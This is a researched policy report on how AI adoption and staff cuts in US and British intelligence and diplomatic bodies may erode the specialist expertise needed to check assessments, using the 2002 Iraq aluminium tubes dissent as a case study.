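# Loss of in-house analytic expertise in foreign ministries and intelligence agencies that rely on AI

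## What does it take to second-guess an intelligence assessment?

Intelligence analysts turn reports about foreign countries into judgements that a government can use. They write assessments, which state what is happening abroad or will probably happen, with some indication of how sure the analysts are. Analysts work for intelligence agencies such as the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and for some foreign ministries. Their assessments can be wrong, since foreign governments hide much of what they do, and the leaders who read them rarely have the background to tell a sound assessment from an unsound one. Governments have relied on in-house expertise to make that distinction, meaning the regional, linguistic and technical knowledge of their own staff rather than of contractors, suppliers or outside scholars. Agencies have begun to give parts of the work to AI systems. Whether this could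 reduce the number of specialists, and how much that would matter, depends first on what the specialists do.

### Who does the analysis

A desk officer in a foreign ministry handles daily business with one or a few countries, such as instructing the embassy, briefing the minister and replying to cables. An analyst carries out no policy and works only on understanding what is happening in a country and why. The US State Department keeps its analysts in a separate office, the Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), which Secretary of State George Marshall established in 1947. The official page *Dept. of State Bureau of Intelligence and Research* describes it as the government's oldest civilian intelligence element. INR does all-source analysis, which combines all kinds of secret and open reporting into one judgement. It is a small office; *Definition of the IC*, an official description from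 2004, lists 300 employees, about three-quarters civil servants and the rest Foreign Service officers, in 19 offices that mirror the department's regional and functional bureaus.

By late September 2026, Michael Vance had led INR for a month, according to Intelligence Online's *Nouveau changement au sein du renseignement diplomatique* (2026). In his written answers as nominee, published in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Department of State Intelligence and Research Mission and Resources* (2026), he attributed the bureau's value to its small cadre, deep regional and functional expertise, and tradition of alternative analysis. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office has a comparable group, called Research Analysts, which it divides into ten groups by region and theme. Their core function includes "policy challenge", according to a vacancy notice in Arbiterz's *FCDO Is Hiring*,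 and keeping policy makers in touch with experts outside government.

Intelligence agencies employ more analysts and divide the work more finely. Some follow a country's politics, others read its press and documents in the original language, and others know how a missile or a reactor works. A forgery case from 2002 shows why a government wants all of these people. A foreign intelligence service had told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a concentrated uranium ore, and in October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about the alleged sale. The *Case Study* of Iraq, a chapter in the 2005 report of the presidential WMD Commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, says that INR told the other agencies that same month that it doubted the papers, but the CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies until several months later.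 The chapter adds that when inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) saw the documents, they recognised them as forgeries at once from their errors: misspelled words, wrong titles for officials and government bodies, an out-of-date law, and a date in July 2000 given as a Wednesday that was actually a Friday. Anyone could have checked the date against a calendar, but spotting the wrong titles and the outdated law required knowledge of how Niger's government works.

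### From raw report to leader

*AI and Expertise*, an article by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. Leaders cannot attend another government's meetings or inspect its missiles, so they rely on others both to observe these things and to interpret what was observed.

In rough outline, an assessment begins when case officers recruit sources, satellites photograph sites, technical services intercept messages and embassies send cables. Processing staff and translators turn this material into reports. An analyst compares each new report with what is already on file and drafts a judgement. Managers review the draft, and analysts in other agencies then "coordinate" on it by agreeing, asking for changes or recording a disagreement. The finished text may be a few paragraphs in the President's Daily Brief or a National Intelligence Estimate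 (NIE), a long paper that sets out the joint view of all the US agencies.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* notes that a finished assessment usually omits the rival hypotheses the analyst considered and the source biases he or she weighed. The WMD Commission criticized the President's Daily Brief more harshly, saying that its articles were too short to convey doubts, its headlines left no room for them, and a series of items on one topic could look like mounting confirmation when they all came from the same source. A president who reads such a brief gets the conclusion without most of the reasoning, and cannot check it by reading more carefully.

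### What an independent check needs

An independent check is a test of an assessment by someone who can reach a judgement from the evidence without relying on the assessment or its author. It is a stronger thing than editing. An editor who knows analytic tradecraft, the working rules about stating sources, confidence, assumptions and alternative explanations, can see that a paper is badly argued. To see that a well-argued paper is false, a reviewer needs more:

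- access to the evidence itself, including the raw reports and what the collectors know about their sources;
- the knowledge to read that evidence;
- time to do so before the decision;
- standing to dissent, so that an objection goes on the record and reaches the people who decide.

Secrecy makes access difficult. In his answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Vance mentioned old computer systems and ever more closed compartments of secret material as barriers for INR's analysts, and he thought the problem was especially acute there. Knowledge is partly tacit, meaning that it is hard to write down and people learn it by working beside those who have it. This know-how matters more when the text under review is fluent, a concern that *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, raises about machine-written assessments. Standing requires more than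 a formal right to object, which does little for an analyst who expects to be punished for using it. In the American Foreign Service Association's *Trust is Gone* (2026), the president of the US diplomats' union says that officers must be able to speak candidly without wondering whether the truth will end their careers.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength tubes, 81 millimetres across, made of an aluminium alloy called 7075-T6. Authorities overseas seized a shipment, and American analysts obtained samples. Iraq had sought more than 100,000 tubes in all, according to Albright (2003).

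The tubes might be rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium isotope, which a bomb needs, from the heavier one. Or they might be bodies for the Nasser 81, an artillery rocket that Iraq had copied from the Italian Medusa and declared to inspectors in 1996.

The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. Together with the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), it argued that their alloy, dimensions, price and tight manufacturing tolerances all went well beyond what a rocket required. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's recognised authority on conventional weapons, thought it "highly unlikely" that they were for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. Analysts also did not want to miss a second Iraqi nuclear programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found one far larger than any intelligence service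 had believed.

The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, examined the same tubes and disagreed. Its specialists accepted that a determined engineer could make rotors out of them, but did not believe Iraq had bought them for that purpose. The WMD Commission explains why.

The tubes' diameter was too small. The department's Oak Ridge laboratory found that such tubes could enrich uranium, but poorly. A prototype that Iraq had built before 1991, with carbon-fibre rotors and German help, had four to five times the separating capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines made with the tubes to produce one bomb a year. It was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 or more, and no country with a secret programme had ever run close to that many.

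The walls were also too thick, though the CIA had a serious reply to this objection. Its analysts said that Iraq would build what it could, and that older designs with aluminium rotors were the only ones it had ever made without extensive foreign help. They pointed to two such designs, named after the engineers Beams and Zippe. The Energy Department's experts answered that Beams had never got his machine past the pilot stage, and that the best Zippe rotor had a thinner wall. A CIA contractor ran spin tests, but the two sides could not agree on what the results meant.

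The tolerances seemed too tight for a rocket, but they also fit a centrifuge poorly, since they were looser than those Iraq had specified for its earlier centrifuges. The tubes would have needed so much reworking to serve as rotors that nobody would have paid for precision beforehand. The department noted that inexperienced engineers who copy a foreign design often specify more precision than they need. The price didn't show that the tubes were meant for centrifuges either. Iraq had paid up to $17.50 a tube, and an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for one without the tight tolerances.

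The best evidence indicated that the tubes were for rockets. Their dimensions, including wall thickness, exactly matched those of the tubes in the 1996 Nasser 81 rocket, and the Energy Department had circulated the figures in August 2001. The Army centre's two rocket analysts later said they had not known these figures, had never received the department's papers and had no access to the IAEA's. One CIA officer proposed tracking down the specifications of the Medusa rocket, but the agency rejected the idea in early September 2002, saying it already knew what the tubes were for.

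That month Congress asked for an NIE on Iraq's weapons, and the agencies finished it in early October. The commission thought the hurry may have cut into the usual review. When the agencies met to coordinate the text, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets imagery, sided with the CIA and DIA on the tubes. The Energy Department and INR dissented. Most agencies judged that the tubes and other purchases gave "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its enrichment programme.

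INR's dissent appears at the end of the estimate's main findings, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the declassified *Key Judgments* (2002). INR accepted the Energy Department experts' judgement that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, and thought they were much more likely to be for artillery rockets. It also cited the very large quantity, the way the Iraqis had tested the tubes, and how little they had done to keep the purchase secret. INR allowed that Iraq might be pursuing a full nuclear weapons programme but considered the evidence "inadequate to support such a judgment". In an annex, it called the reports of uranium purchases in Africa "highly dubious".

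After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, the team that the United States sent to look for the weapons, found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991. It concluded that the best explanation for the tubes was the 81-millimetre rocket. Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications because the rockets flew inaccurately, and in some cases because they wanted to look busy in front of a demanding superior. Iraq already owned 500 tons of aluminium shafts in a diameter better suited to centrifuges, and was using them to make rockets. Some details did not fit this explanation, such as Iraq's acceptance of cruder home-made tubes just before the war, and the group attributed these to bad management and fear.

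Two American inquiries then examined what had gone wrong. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report of July 2004, as summarised in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004), found that the information available before the war had pointed to rockets and that the CIA's first account of its tests was misleading and in places incorrect. The Silberman-Robb commission agreed, and stressed that getting this right had not required guessing Saddam Hussein's intentions, since the question was largely technical and the facts were "known or knowable".

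### Why the dissent did not change the decision

Specialists caught the error more than a year before the war, but not all the experts were right. The Army centre's analysts, who were experts by title, made what the commission called the most egregious mistake of the affair. The Energy Department was right about the tubes, but other purchases and the Niger story led it to agree, wrongly, with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Its analyst at the NIE meetings denied any political pressure, yet told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" with the opposite view. Only INR was right about both the tubes and the programme, and it relied on the Energy Department's laboratories for the engineering. If those laboratories had not employed people who understood centrifuges, INR would have had only circumstantial reasons to set against the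 CIA's technical ones.

A one-page summary of the NIE that went to President Bush in early October 2002 included the objection from both dissenting departments, as the National Journal (2006) reported. The CIA also told senior officials that the agencies disagreed, though it added that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi cover story. By then members of the administration had committed themselves in public. On 8 September Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had said on CNN that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". Her staff had known of the nuclear experts' doubts for almost a year, according to a 2004 New York Times investigation (available in a copy entitled *Alluminium tubes*).

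The public heard even less. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that the unclassified version of the estimate omitted the dissents by INR and the Energy Department, and used phrases such as "most analysts assess" where agencies had disagreed. The White House did not release the relevant excerpts until July 2003, after the invasion.

It is uncertain how far a better estimate would have altered events. John McLaughlin, then acting head of US intelligence, argued in 2004 that anybody who read the whole document would have found plenty to debate. Kerr notes that Vice President Cheney had asserted, before the estimate existed, that Iraq was developing nuclear weapons. Congress, rather than the administration, had asked for the estimate. Both inquiries found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements, although three Democratic senators thought that the administration's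 public statements and repeated requests for revision amounted to pressure. The record does establish that people with access, knowledge and enough time had reached the right answer and put their objection in writing, but that it carried too little weight. Expertise is therefore necessary to check an assessment, but a government that keeps all its specialists may still fail to act on the mistakes they find, even when deciding whether to go to war.

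### How a government loses the ability to check

Specialists can stop being a check in several ways, and a headcount registers only some of them.

Skill decay is the decline of an ability through lack of practice. An analyst whose skills decay loses knowledge needed to second-guess an assessment, but keeps the clearance, the post and the right to object. The analyst may also work more slowly. Colleagues may not notice the decline, because the analyst's position has not changed.

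Failure to acquire skill means that a novice never gains an ability because a machine does the work through which people used to learn it. Here too knowledge is missing, but the damage comes later, when experienced staff retire and their successors inherit the standing to dissent without being able to tell when they should. The case of the Army's rocket analysts suggests how a check by such successors would look from outside. No inquiry traced the analysts' mistake to lack of practice or poor training. But they had the title and the deference of other agencies while lacking one crucial set of measurements, and their endorsement made a wrong assessment look safer.

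Attrition, the share of specialists who leave in a year through resignation, retirement, dismissal or reassignment, is the most visible of these losses and takes away the most at once. Departing specialists take with them their knowledge, contacts, clearances and a reputation that made others listen. Those who stay take over the vacant portfolios and have less time for each. Hansler (2026), in *As global crises multiply, scores of US diplomats say they have been forced out*, reports a union estimate that the State Department lost about 2,000 Foreign Service officers in 2025, along with the department's reply that talk of a hollowing-out is "false". The estimate includes departures of every kind and does not show how many were area specialists.

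Iraq's own nuclear programme lost expertise in this way. The Iraq Survey Group found that the collective know-how of its nuclear scientists had decayed since 1991, although the NIE had cited Iraq's efforts to keep them together as a sign that the programme was coming back. Managers had moved many of the scientists to military factories, where some kept using their skills, and others went abroad as the economy declined. In the late 1990s Saddam Hussein raised salaries and paid for joint projects with universities to employ the former staff. Former senior officials told the survey group that, in the conditions of 2002, Iraq could not have restarted the programme even on a direct order.

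## Are agencies already replacing specialists with AI?

US intelligence agencies now use AI to search and summarise open sources, and the CIA plans to build it into every system its analysts use. Over the same period, the office that coordinates the agencies has lost a third or more of its staff, including senior officers who oversaw analysis of Russia, China and Europe. The officials who cut the office cited its size, its cost and the people in it as reasons, and none of them said that AI could do the work instead.

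### The CIA's first machine-generated report

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced that the agency had used AI to produce an intelligence report for the first time. He was speaking in Washington at a conference held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. Accounts of the speech differ on how much of the report AI wrote.

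Sources differ on how large a role AI played in the CIA report. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* says only that the agency "used AI" to generate it. *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary by the event's host, SCSP, calls it "AI-assisted", which suggests that people did a good part of the work. Politico, in an article reposted as Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), called it the agency's first "autonomous" report. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* cites Politico but calls the report "fully autonomous". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), published eight days after the speech, makes the strongest claim in its headline, but later says only that the report "may be" the first with no human involvement.

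The claim that no human took part rests on paraphrase, since none of these accounts quotes Ellis on the point. "Autonomous" may be a reporter's word, or it may come from another part of the speech, where Ellis predicted that within a decade the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". All the accounts say that AI generated a report and that the CIA had never done this before. They do not give the report's subject or length, or say whether an officer corrected it before anyone relied on it.

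It is also unclear what kind of report it was. At the CIA, an "intelligence report" can be an assessment or a write-up of what one source said, which analysts then weigh against other information. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), an enthusiastic account by a technologist who was in the audience, calls the report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, which recruits spies. If he heard correctly, the AI may have written up raw material rather than assessed what it meant. No other account mentions that directorate, and Politico's article treats the report as part of the CIA's analytic work.

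### AI "co-workers"

Ellis said that within a couple of years the CIA will have AI "co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms, using a classified form of generative AI. They will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards, and flag trends in incoming material for analysts to examine. He described these tasks as basic and said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts".

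Editing for clarity is a basic task, but drafting key judgments requires analysis. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the analysis was deciding whether to call the evidence "compelling" or "inadequate". An analyst who starts from a machine's draft can still change the word, but only after noticing that it is wrong. Checking the draft against tradecraft standards is a form of editing and won't do much to help the analyst notice a wrong word.

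Ellis still had a reasonable case for the plan. According to SCSP, the CIA wants to free its officers from routine sifting to spend more time on critical thinking, mentoring and difficult judgements. The extra time and mentoring would both strengthen independent checks. Whether analysts would get this time depends on how many the agency keeps once sifting takes fewer hours.

Wayne McCool, a former CIA executive, told the same conference that analysts should experiment widely with AI tools but that policymakers should not see unrefined output. Ellis's longer-term plan, under which officers manage teams of AI agents, would make it harder to keep such output from policymakers, because each officer would have more machine-written text to examine.

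### Tools already in use

The CIA has built a generative AI platform called Osiris, which summarises large amounts of open-source material. All 18 US intelligence agencies use it, according to ExecutiveBiz, a trade site that was promoting an industry conference. The Defense Intelligence Agency has put its own language model, ChatDIA, on a top-secret government network. Eric Miller, the agency's senior adviser on open sources, said that it also wanted AI to make sense of open-source data and then a further automated process to get the resulting reports out faster.

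Some of this work involves reading material that nobody had time to read before, so using AI for it does not replace a specialist. In 2019 the DIA used AI in Operation Sable Spear to search unclassified data for companies and people involved in trafficking Chinese fentanyl. Brian Drake, then the agency's director of AI, said the agency could not have done this without AI. Translation is different because linguists already do it. The CIA tested AI for translation among some 300 projects in 2025.

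In a national security memorandum of June 2026, President Trump told the agencies to speed up their purchases of AI and expand their partnerships with companies, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026). Collins also relays a report that the National Security Agency would begin a reorganisation in October, with one of its new mission centres devoted to AI, and expected the new structure to be fully working in January 2027.

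CIA director John Ratcliffe said in a speech on 30 June that his agency was buying technology faster. The CIA published the speech as Ratcliffe (2026), *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*. He said that buying a technology for the whole agency used to take as long as 24 months on average, plus at least nine more for the security assessment. The CIA now aims to complete most purchases within six months, he said, and had made nearly 400 in half a year. He also said that the agency would take "smart risks" with AI and correct its course as it went.

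These numbers are a better measure of agencies' effort to adopt AI than of their reliance on it. Three hundred projects could include many small trials, and a purchase may have nothing to do with analysis. To tell whether AI is displacing specialists, we would need to know which tasks analysts have stopped doing themselves and how often they overrule the AI. Ratcliffe did not give this information, nor did Ellis in his reported remarks.

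Semafor notes that both the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, were using AI in 2024. Sir Richard Moore, a former chief of MI6, told the SCSP conference that AI shortens the time needed to pick up battlefield information and act on it. A small analytic office in a foreign ministry may find AI harder to adopt, given the old computer systems Vance described at INR.

### The shrinking of the coordinating office

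Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because intelligence agencies had failed to share what they knew. The office oversees the other agencies and borrows much of its staff from them. It has shrunk under Tulsi Gabbard and her successor, Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official without national security experience who became acting director on 19 June 2026.

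The government classifies the exact size of its intelligence workforce, so the published counts differ. According to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*, ODNI had about 2,000 people in January 2025 and about 1,300 when Gabbard left in mid-June 2026. Data that the administration gave Congress in July showed about 200 departures since 1 June. Subtracting these from 1,300 leaves 1,100, but this may subtract some departures twice, because some of the 200 left before Gabbard did.

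Other accounts start from different totals:

- ODNI said in August 2025 that more than 500 employees had left and that this was nearly 30% of its staff, as MeriTalk reported. That implies a starting figure of about 1,700 or somewhat more. MeriTalk itself gives a historical range of 1,600 to 2,000.
- A Reuters report, printed as The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director*, put Gabbard's reduction at about 40%. A fall from 2,000 to 1,300 would be 35%.
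- Gabbard's restructuring plan, called ODNI 2.0, aimed at a cut of nearly 50% by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* describes the 2025 target as about 1,300 people, which is a good deal less drastic.
- On 28 July Pulte announced a 30% reduction and said that a fifth and "near final" round was under way, without disclosing how many people it affected, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*. If he was counting from 1,300, about 900 would remain.

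A reader who sees "30%", "40%" and "50%" in different articles should not add them together, since they overlap and have different starting points.

A smaller ODNI also does not mean that the government has lost the same number of specialists. In Pulte's first days the office removed 51 people, according to CBS News, but it dismissed only six and sent the other 45 back to the agencies that had lent them. A Russia analyst who returns to the CIA can still analyse Russia, so the government keeps that person's knowledge but loses their help in bringing the agencies together. Others left altogether. Reuters reported that after Gabbard's restructuring ODNI labelled some employees "excess to need", and managers later told those who remained to look for work elsewhere.

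### The National Intelligence Council

The staff losses that most directly affect independent checks were at the National Intelligence Council, the part of ODNI that writes National Intelligence Estimates and other joint assessments. By July 2026, about 20 of its people had been removed or had chosen to leave, including the senior officers who oversaw analysis on Russia, China and Europe. The administration also placed the council's top official on administrative leave. Gabbard's cuts the year before included firing two CIA officers who served there.

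Twenty is a small number beside the hundreds who left ODNI, but these officers had the unusual job of deciding which agencies' evidence went into a joint assessment. They also had to get the other agencies to agree or record why they did not, as with INR's dissent on the aluminium tubes. The CIA has also stopped contributing to some of the council's assessments because of a feud with ODNI, people familiar with the matter told Reuters.

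Gabbard had counted on the council to preserve expertise. According to MeriTalk, her ODNI 2.0 plan was to move core functions and specialists from three centres into the council and one other directorate. The centres covered foreign influence, weapons proliferation and biosecurity, and cyber threats. The later departures weakened one of the two places meant to take in these specialists. At the confirmation hearing of Jay Clayton, Trump's nominee to succeed Gabbard, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand urged him to restore the centres. He declined to commit to that, but said he would consider whether they needed more resources or coordination.

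Clayton took office in August and has since tried to undo part of the reduction. The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*, citing the New York Times, says he wants ODNI to return to its traditional functions, including coordination among the agencies. NBC News reported on 6 November that he was asking some former employees to come back (quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts*, 2026). Lynch (2026), *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings*, quotes more of the NBC report, which says Clayton has so far concentrated on people whom ODNI had sent back to their home agencies. They should be the easiest to recover because they still work for the government.

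### What the CIA wants from its own staff

Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, spoke at a cybersecurity conference in Washington on 8 September 2026. Asked to imagine the agency in five years, he said he wanted an elite workforce and "a minimal workforce", with "more technical background than it has today", MeriTalk reported. He said a scientific or engineering degree helps, but he did not make one a condition of joining.

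In the same speech he said that the CIA was meeting all its hiring goals for the year and bringing in its largest class of Directorate of Operations officers in 20 years. This means the agency is not simply handing its work to machines, but operations officers collect intelligence, so their numbers are little evidence of what is happening to the people who analyse it. Hiring figures also leave out resignations and retirements, so they cannot show whether the agency as a whole is growing.

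"Minimal" could mean a smaller CIA or one that adds only the people it needs. The call for technical knowledge is clearer. Ellis argued that competition with China requires different expertise because private companies, rather than governments and armed forces, now hold much of the relevant information. Ratcliffe had made a similar point in June, saying that more officers would have to be as comfortable with code as with human sources. He did not mention languages or regional knowledge, but he was speaking at a cloud-computing conference, where those topics were unlikely to come up.

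More technical staff could help the CIA catch its own mistakes, but an officer trained in software could not have done the work of the Energy Department's centrifuge specialists in 2002. If the CIA raises its share of technical staff while keeping its headcount low, it will have fewer posts for people hired mainly for their knowledge of a language or country, unless it can find recruits who also have technical skills.

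### Did AI cause the cuts?

The people responsible for shrinking ODNI gave their reasons publicly. Trump told the Wall Street Journal in June 2026 that he would like the office to be smaller and that many people there "shouldn't be there". Lynch thinks he meant staff who had worked in the Biden and Obama administrations. An ODNI spokeswoman said Gabbard's first reduction had saved nearly $1 billion. Pulte wrote about removing "redundant, or noncritical, personnel" and refocusing the office on "the law, and the statute". Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought the office had grown far beyond its mandate and proposed limiting it to 650 full-time employees.

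These reasons are partly budgetary and partly political, and it is hard to say how much weight each carried. Neither Trump's allies nor his critics were talking about AI when they argued over the cuts. His critics regard the talk of efficiency as a cover. Julia Curlee, who worked on intelligence programmes in his White House and recently resigned from the CIA after 20 years as an analyst, said that ODNI seemed to be "just a fat target to punish the 'deep state'". But Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, also accepted that there was room for responsible reductions, though they objected to further large cuts and to an acting director making them.

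The timing also suggests that AI was not the main cause. ODNI had already lost nearly 30% of its staff by August 2025, but in April 2026 Ellis was still describing AI co-workers as a plan for the next couple of years. The cuts also did not fall where the tools are most useful. Osiris summarises text, whereas the council's senior officers spent much of their time getting rival agencies to agree on a joint judgement. The cuts largely spared the National Counterterrorism Center, whose analysts presumably have as much material to sift as anyone at ODNI.

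AI may still have made the cuts easier to accept. An official who expects software to do some of the work has less reason to defend a post, and need not say so publicly. An agency can also replace a specialist without dismissing anyone, by not filling the post when its holder retires. Because staffing figures are classified, outsiders might not notice for years. Ellis's remarks in September come closest to linking technology with staffing, since he mentioned a smaller or leaner workforce and a more technical one in the same sentence. But he was stating an aim and did not, as reported, say that AI would take over the work of particular specialists. A budget request that abolished language posts because a translation system had made them unnecessary would be much stronger evidence.

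Staff cuts could also lead an agency to rely more on AI. ODNI was investing in the technology as it shrank. In January 2026 its research arm introduced five new AI research efforts (IARPA, 2026). Managers who have lost experienced analysts but must produce the same number of assessments have a reason to use whatever such projects deliver. They would also have fewer people able to tell when the output is wrong.

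## How could reliance on AI thin the corps of specialists?

An agency that relies on AI could lose in-house expertise because its specialists fall out of practice, its trainees learn less, and its managers hire fewer trainees when the work gets done without them. Agencies publish too little to show whether this is happening, so the argument relies mainly on reasoning about how analysts learn, on economists' models and on hiring in other white-collar jobs. The supply of language graduates is better documented. It is shrinking, but for reasons that have little to do with AI.

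### Practice and apprenticeship

Suppose an analyst reads the Iranian press in Persian every morning. Her agency brings in a tool that summarises the same papers in English, and she starts opening the originals only when a summary looks odd. She covers more papers, but after a few years she reads Persian more slowly and misses allusions she would once have caught. Fewer summaries then look odd to her, so she opens fewer originals, which weakens her Persian further. Researchers have looked for similar skill decay in other kinds of work, with varied results.

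Specialists would keep their skills if managers gave them time to work regularly without the tool. A staff officer with experience in the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence community argues in War on the Rocks that agencies should automate much of their routine paperwork, but warns that too much automation will erode their staff's critical thinking. The writer advises officers to frame a problem themselves before turning to AI. Similarly, a linguist could read some of the originals before seeing any summary.

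Trainees face a different problem, because they do not yet have the skill. They learn by translating, sorting incoming reports and writing first drafts for a senior colleague to correct. After a year of sorting, for example, they know which sources merely repeat each other. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes such entry-level tasks as "the curriculum" of a profession. If a machine writes the first draft, the trainee loses the chance to make mistakes and have a senior colleague explain them.

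The resulting failure to acquire skill takes years to show. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper about software development, points out that nobody expects a junior developer whose learning suffered in 2025 to do senior work until 2030 to 2035. Today's senior staff may also give a misleading impression of how safe the tools are. *From Junior to Senior* (2026) reports that senior engineers relied on what they had learned before AI when deciding how to use it, whereas juniors had to deliberately hold back from using it in order to learn. An analyst who joins in 2026 will not have that earlier experience.

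An agency could keep training people by giving them harder work sooner. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a profession in which a tool takes over the routine core and leaves only the tasks that need judgement. In this model, juniors become experts only if they do some of those tasks unaided and answer for the result, which lowers the quality of the employer's work. A law firm might accept a few weaker memos, but an intelligence agency would be giving beginners the questions where mistakes do the most harm. It would probably prefer to have them repeat work that the machine has already done. That protects the quality of its reports, but the agency then pays salaries for translations that nobody needs, which is hard to defend in a budget hearing.

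### Hiring, promotion and departing mentors

Budget pressure matters most when someone retires. If an office can produce its usual number of papers with fewer people, its head will struggle to explain why it needs another trainee. Leaving one post empty does no visible harm, so it is even harder to justify filling the next vacancy.

Something like this may be happening in private firms. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that early-career hiring fell 16% in the American occupations most exposed to AI, while demand for experienced workers held steady. An August 2026 update by the same three economists, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs 19% below that of their peers. Economists dispute how much of the gap AI caused.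 Researchers also found a decline in early-career employment in Denmark, but the firms that had adopted AI mostly reorganised their work instead of cutting staff.

Hiring a fixed number of recruits each year, regardless of workload, would block this route. So would managers who look far enough ahead. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, has said that firing juniors because AI can do their jobs is the dumbest thing he had ever heard, since in ten years nobody would have learned anything. But an agency head who serves for three years saves money by hiring fewer recruits and leaves the shortage to a successor.

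Promotion criteria can discourage analysts from specializing even where hiring continues. An analyst who spends two years learning Pashto writes fewer papers than a colleague who becomes good at directing AI tools, and the gap widens as the tools let people write more. If promotion panels count papers and turnaround times, ambitious analysts will see less reason to specialize, and those who care most about a region may leave for a university or a company. Ellis's wish for more technical staff at the CIA could also discourage such people from applying. A separate career track for deep specialists, with its own panels and pay, would remove much of the incentive to avoid specializing.

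When experienced specialists leave, they take tacit knowledge with them. An agency can ask a retiring Russia analyst to write down what she knows and to correct the AI's drafts for a year. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls this arrangement the "codifier's curse", in which experts supply the data that automates their own work, while the system does nothing to renew the human ability to notice the AI's mistakes. The analyst can record that a certain Russian official is unreliable, but she may be unable to explain how she knew. A junior colleague would have learned this by watching her handle his statements for several years. A long overlap with her successor would preserve more of her knowledge than a written handover, but the agency would have to pay two people for one post, and if it has cut its intake, it may have no successor to train.

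### The supply of graduates

Agencies hire many of their linguists and area specialists from universities, which need enough students to keep a course open. If governments advertised fewer jobs for Persian speakers, fewer students would choose Persian, and universities would close the courses. Agencies that later wanted Persian speakers would have to train them from the beginning. Universities are already closing such courses, but there is little sign so far that governments are advertising fewer jobs.

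British undergraduate courses in language and area studies accepted 19,930 students in 2019 and 15,115 in 2025, a drop of about 24%, according to *Three UK universities announced language course closures in 2026* (2026) in The Tab, a student news site. Nottingham is closing its modern languages department, and Leicester plans to do the same. Edinburgh told staff in September 2026 that it would admit no new students to more than 90 degree programmes, 48 of them in its School of Literatures, Languages and Cultures. Many are unusual pairings, such as Arabic with Ancient Greek, so dropping them need not end the teaching of Arabic. But Edinburgh is also ending Persian Studies and three joint degrees in Persian. The universities cite costs and low student numbers.

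In the United States, the supply of specialists is shrinking largely for political reasons. Title VI of the Higher Education Act of 1965 funds university centres that specialise in world regions, as well as Foreign Language and Area Studies (FLAS) fellowships. A dean at the University of Wisconsin–Madison says in Urban Milwaukee's *Federal Cuts Threaten Wisconsin's Foreign Language Programs* that graduates of these programmes go on to work in consulates and in the State and Defense Departments. In September 2025 the Department of Education told universities that it would not continue their Title VI grants, saying the programmes were "inconsistent with Administration priorities" and did not advance American interests or values. It moved the year's money, about $85 million, to historically Black and tribal colleges.

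The cuts affected universities quickly. Ohio State's Slavic and East European centre was losing nearly $500,000 a year, according to its *Update on U.S. Department of Education Funds* (2025). A graduate student in Russian studies at Indiana University lost his fellowship a few weeks into term and took out loans. At least 80 centres and programmes asked the department to reconsider, according to ASEEES's *NewsNet* (2026), but it had already given the money away. The State News' *Trump administration cuts diminish foreign language education at MSU* (2025) attributes a fall in language students at Michigan State University that autumn to the cuts, but the notices went out only in September, so the cuts probably don't explain all of it.

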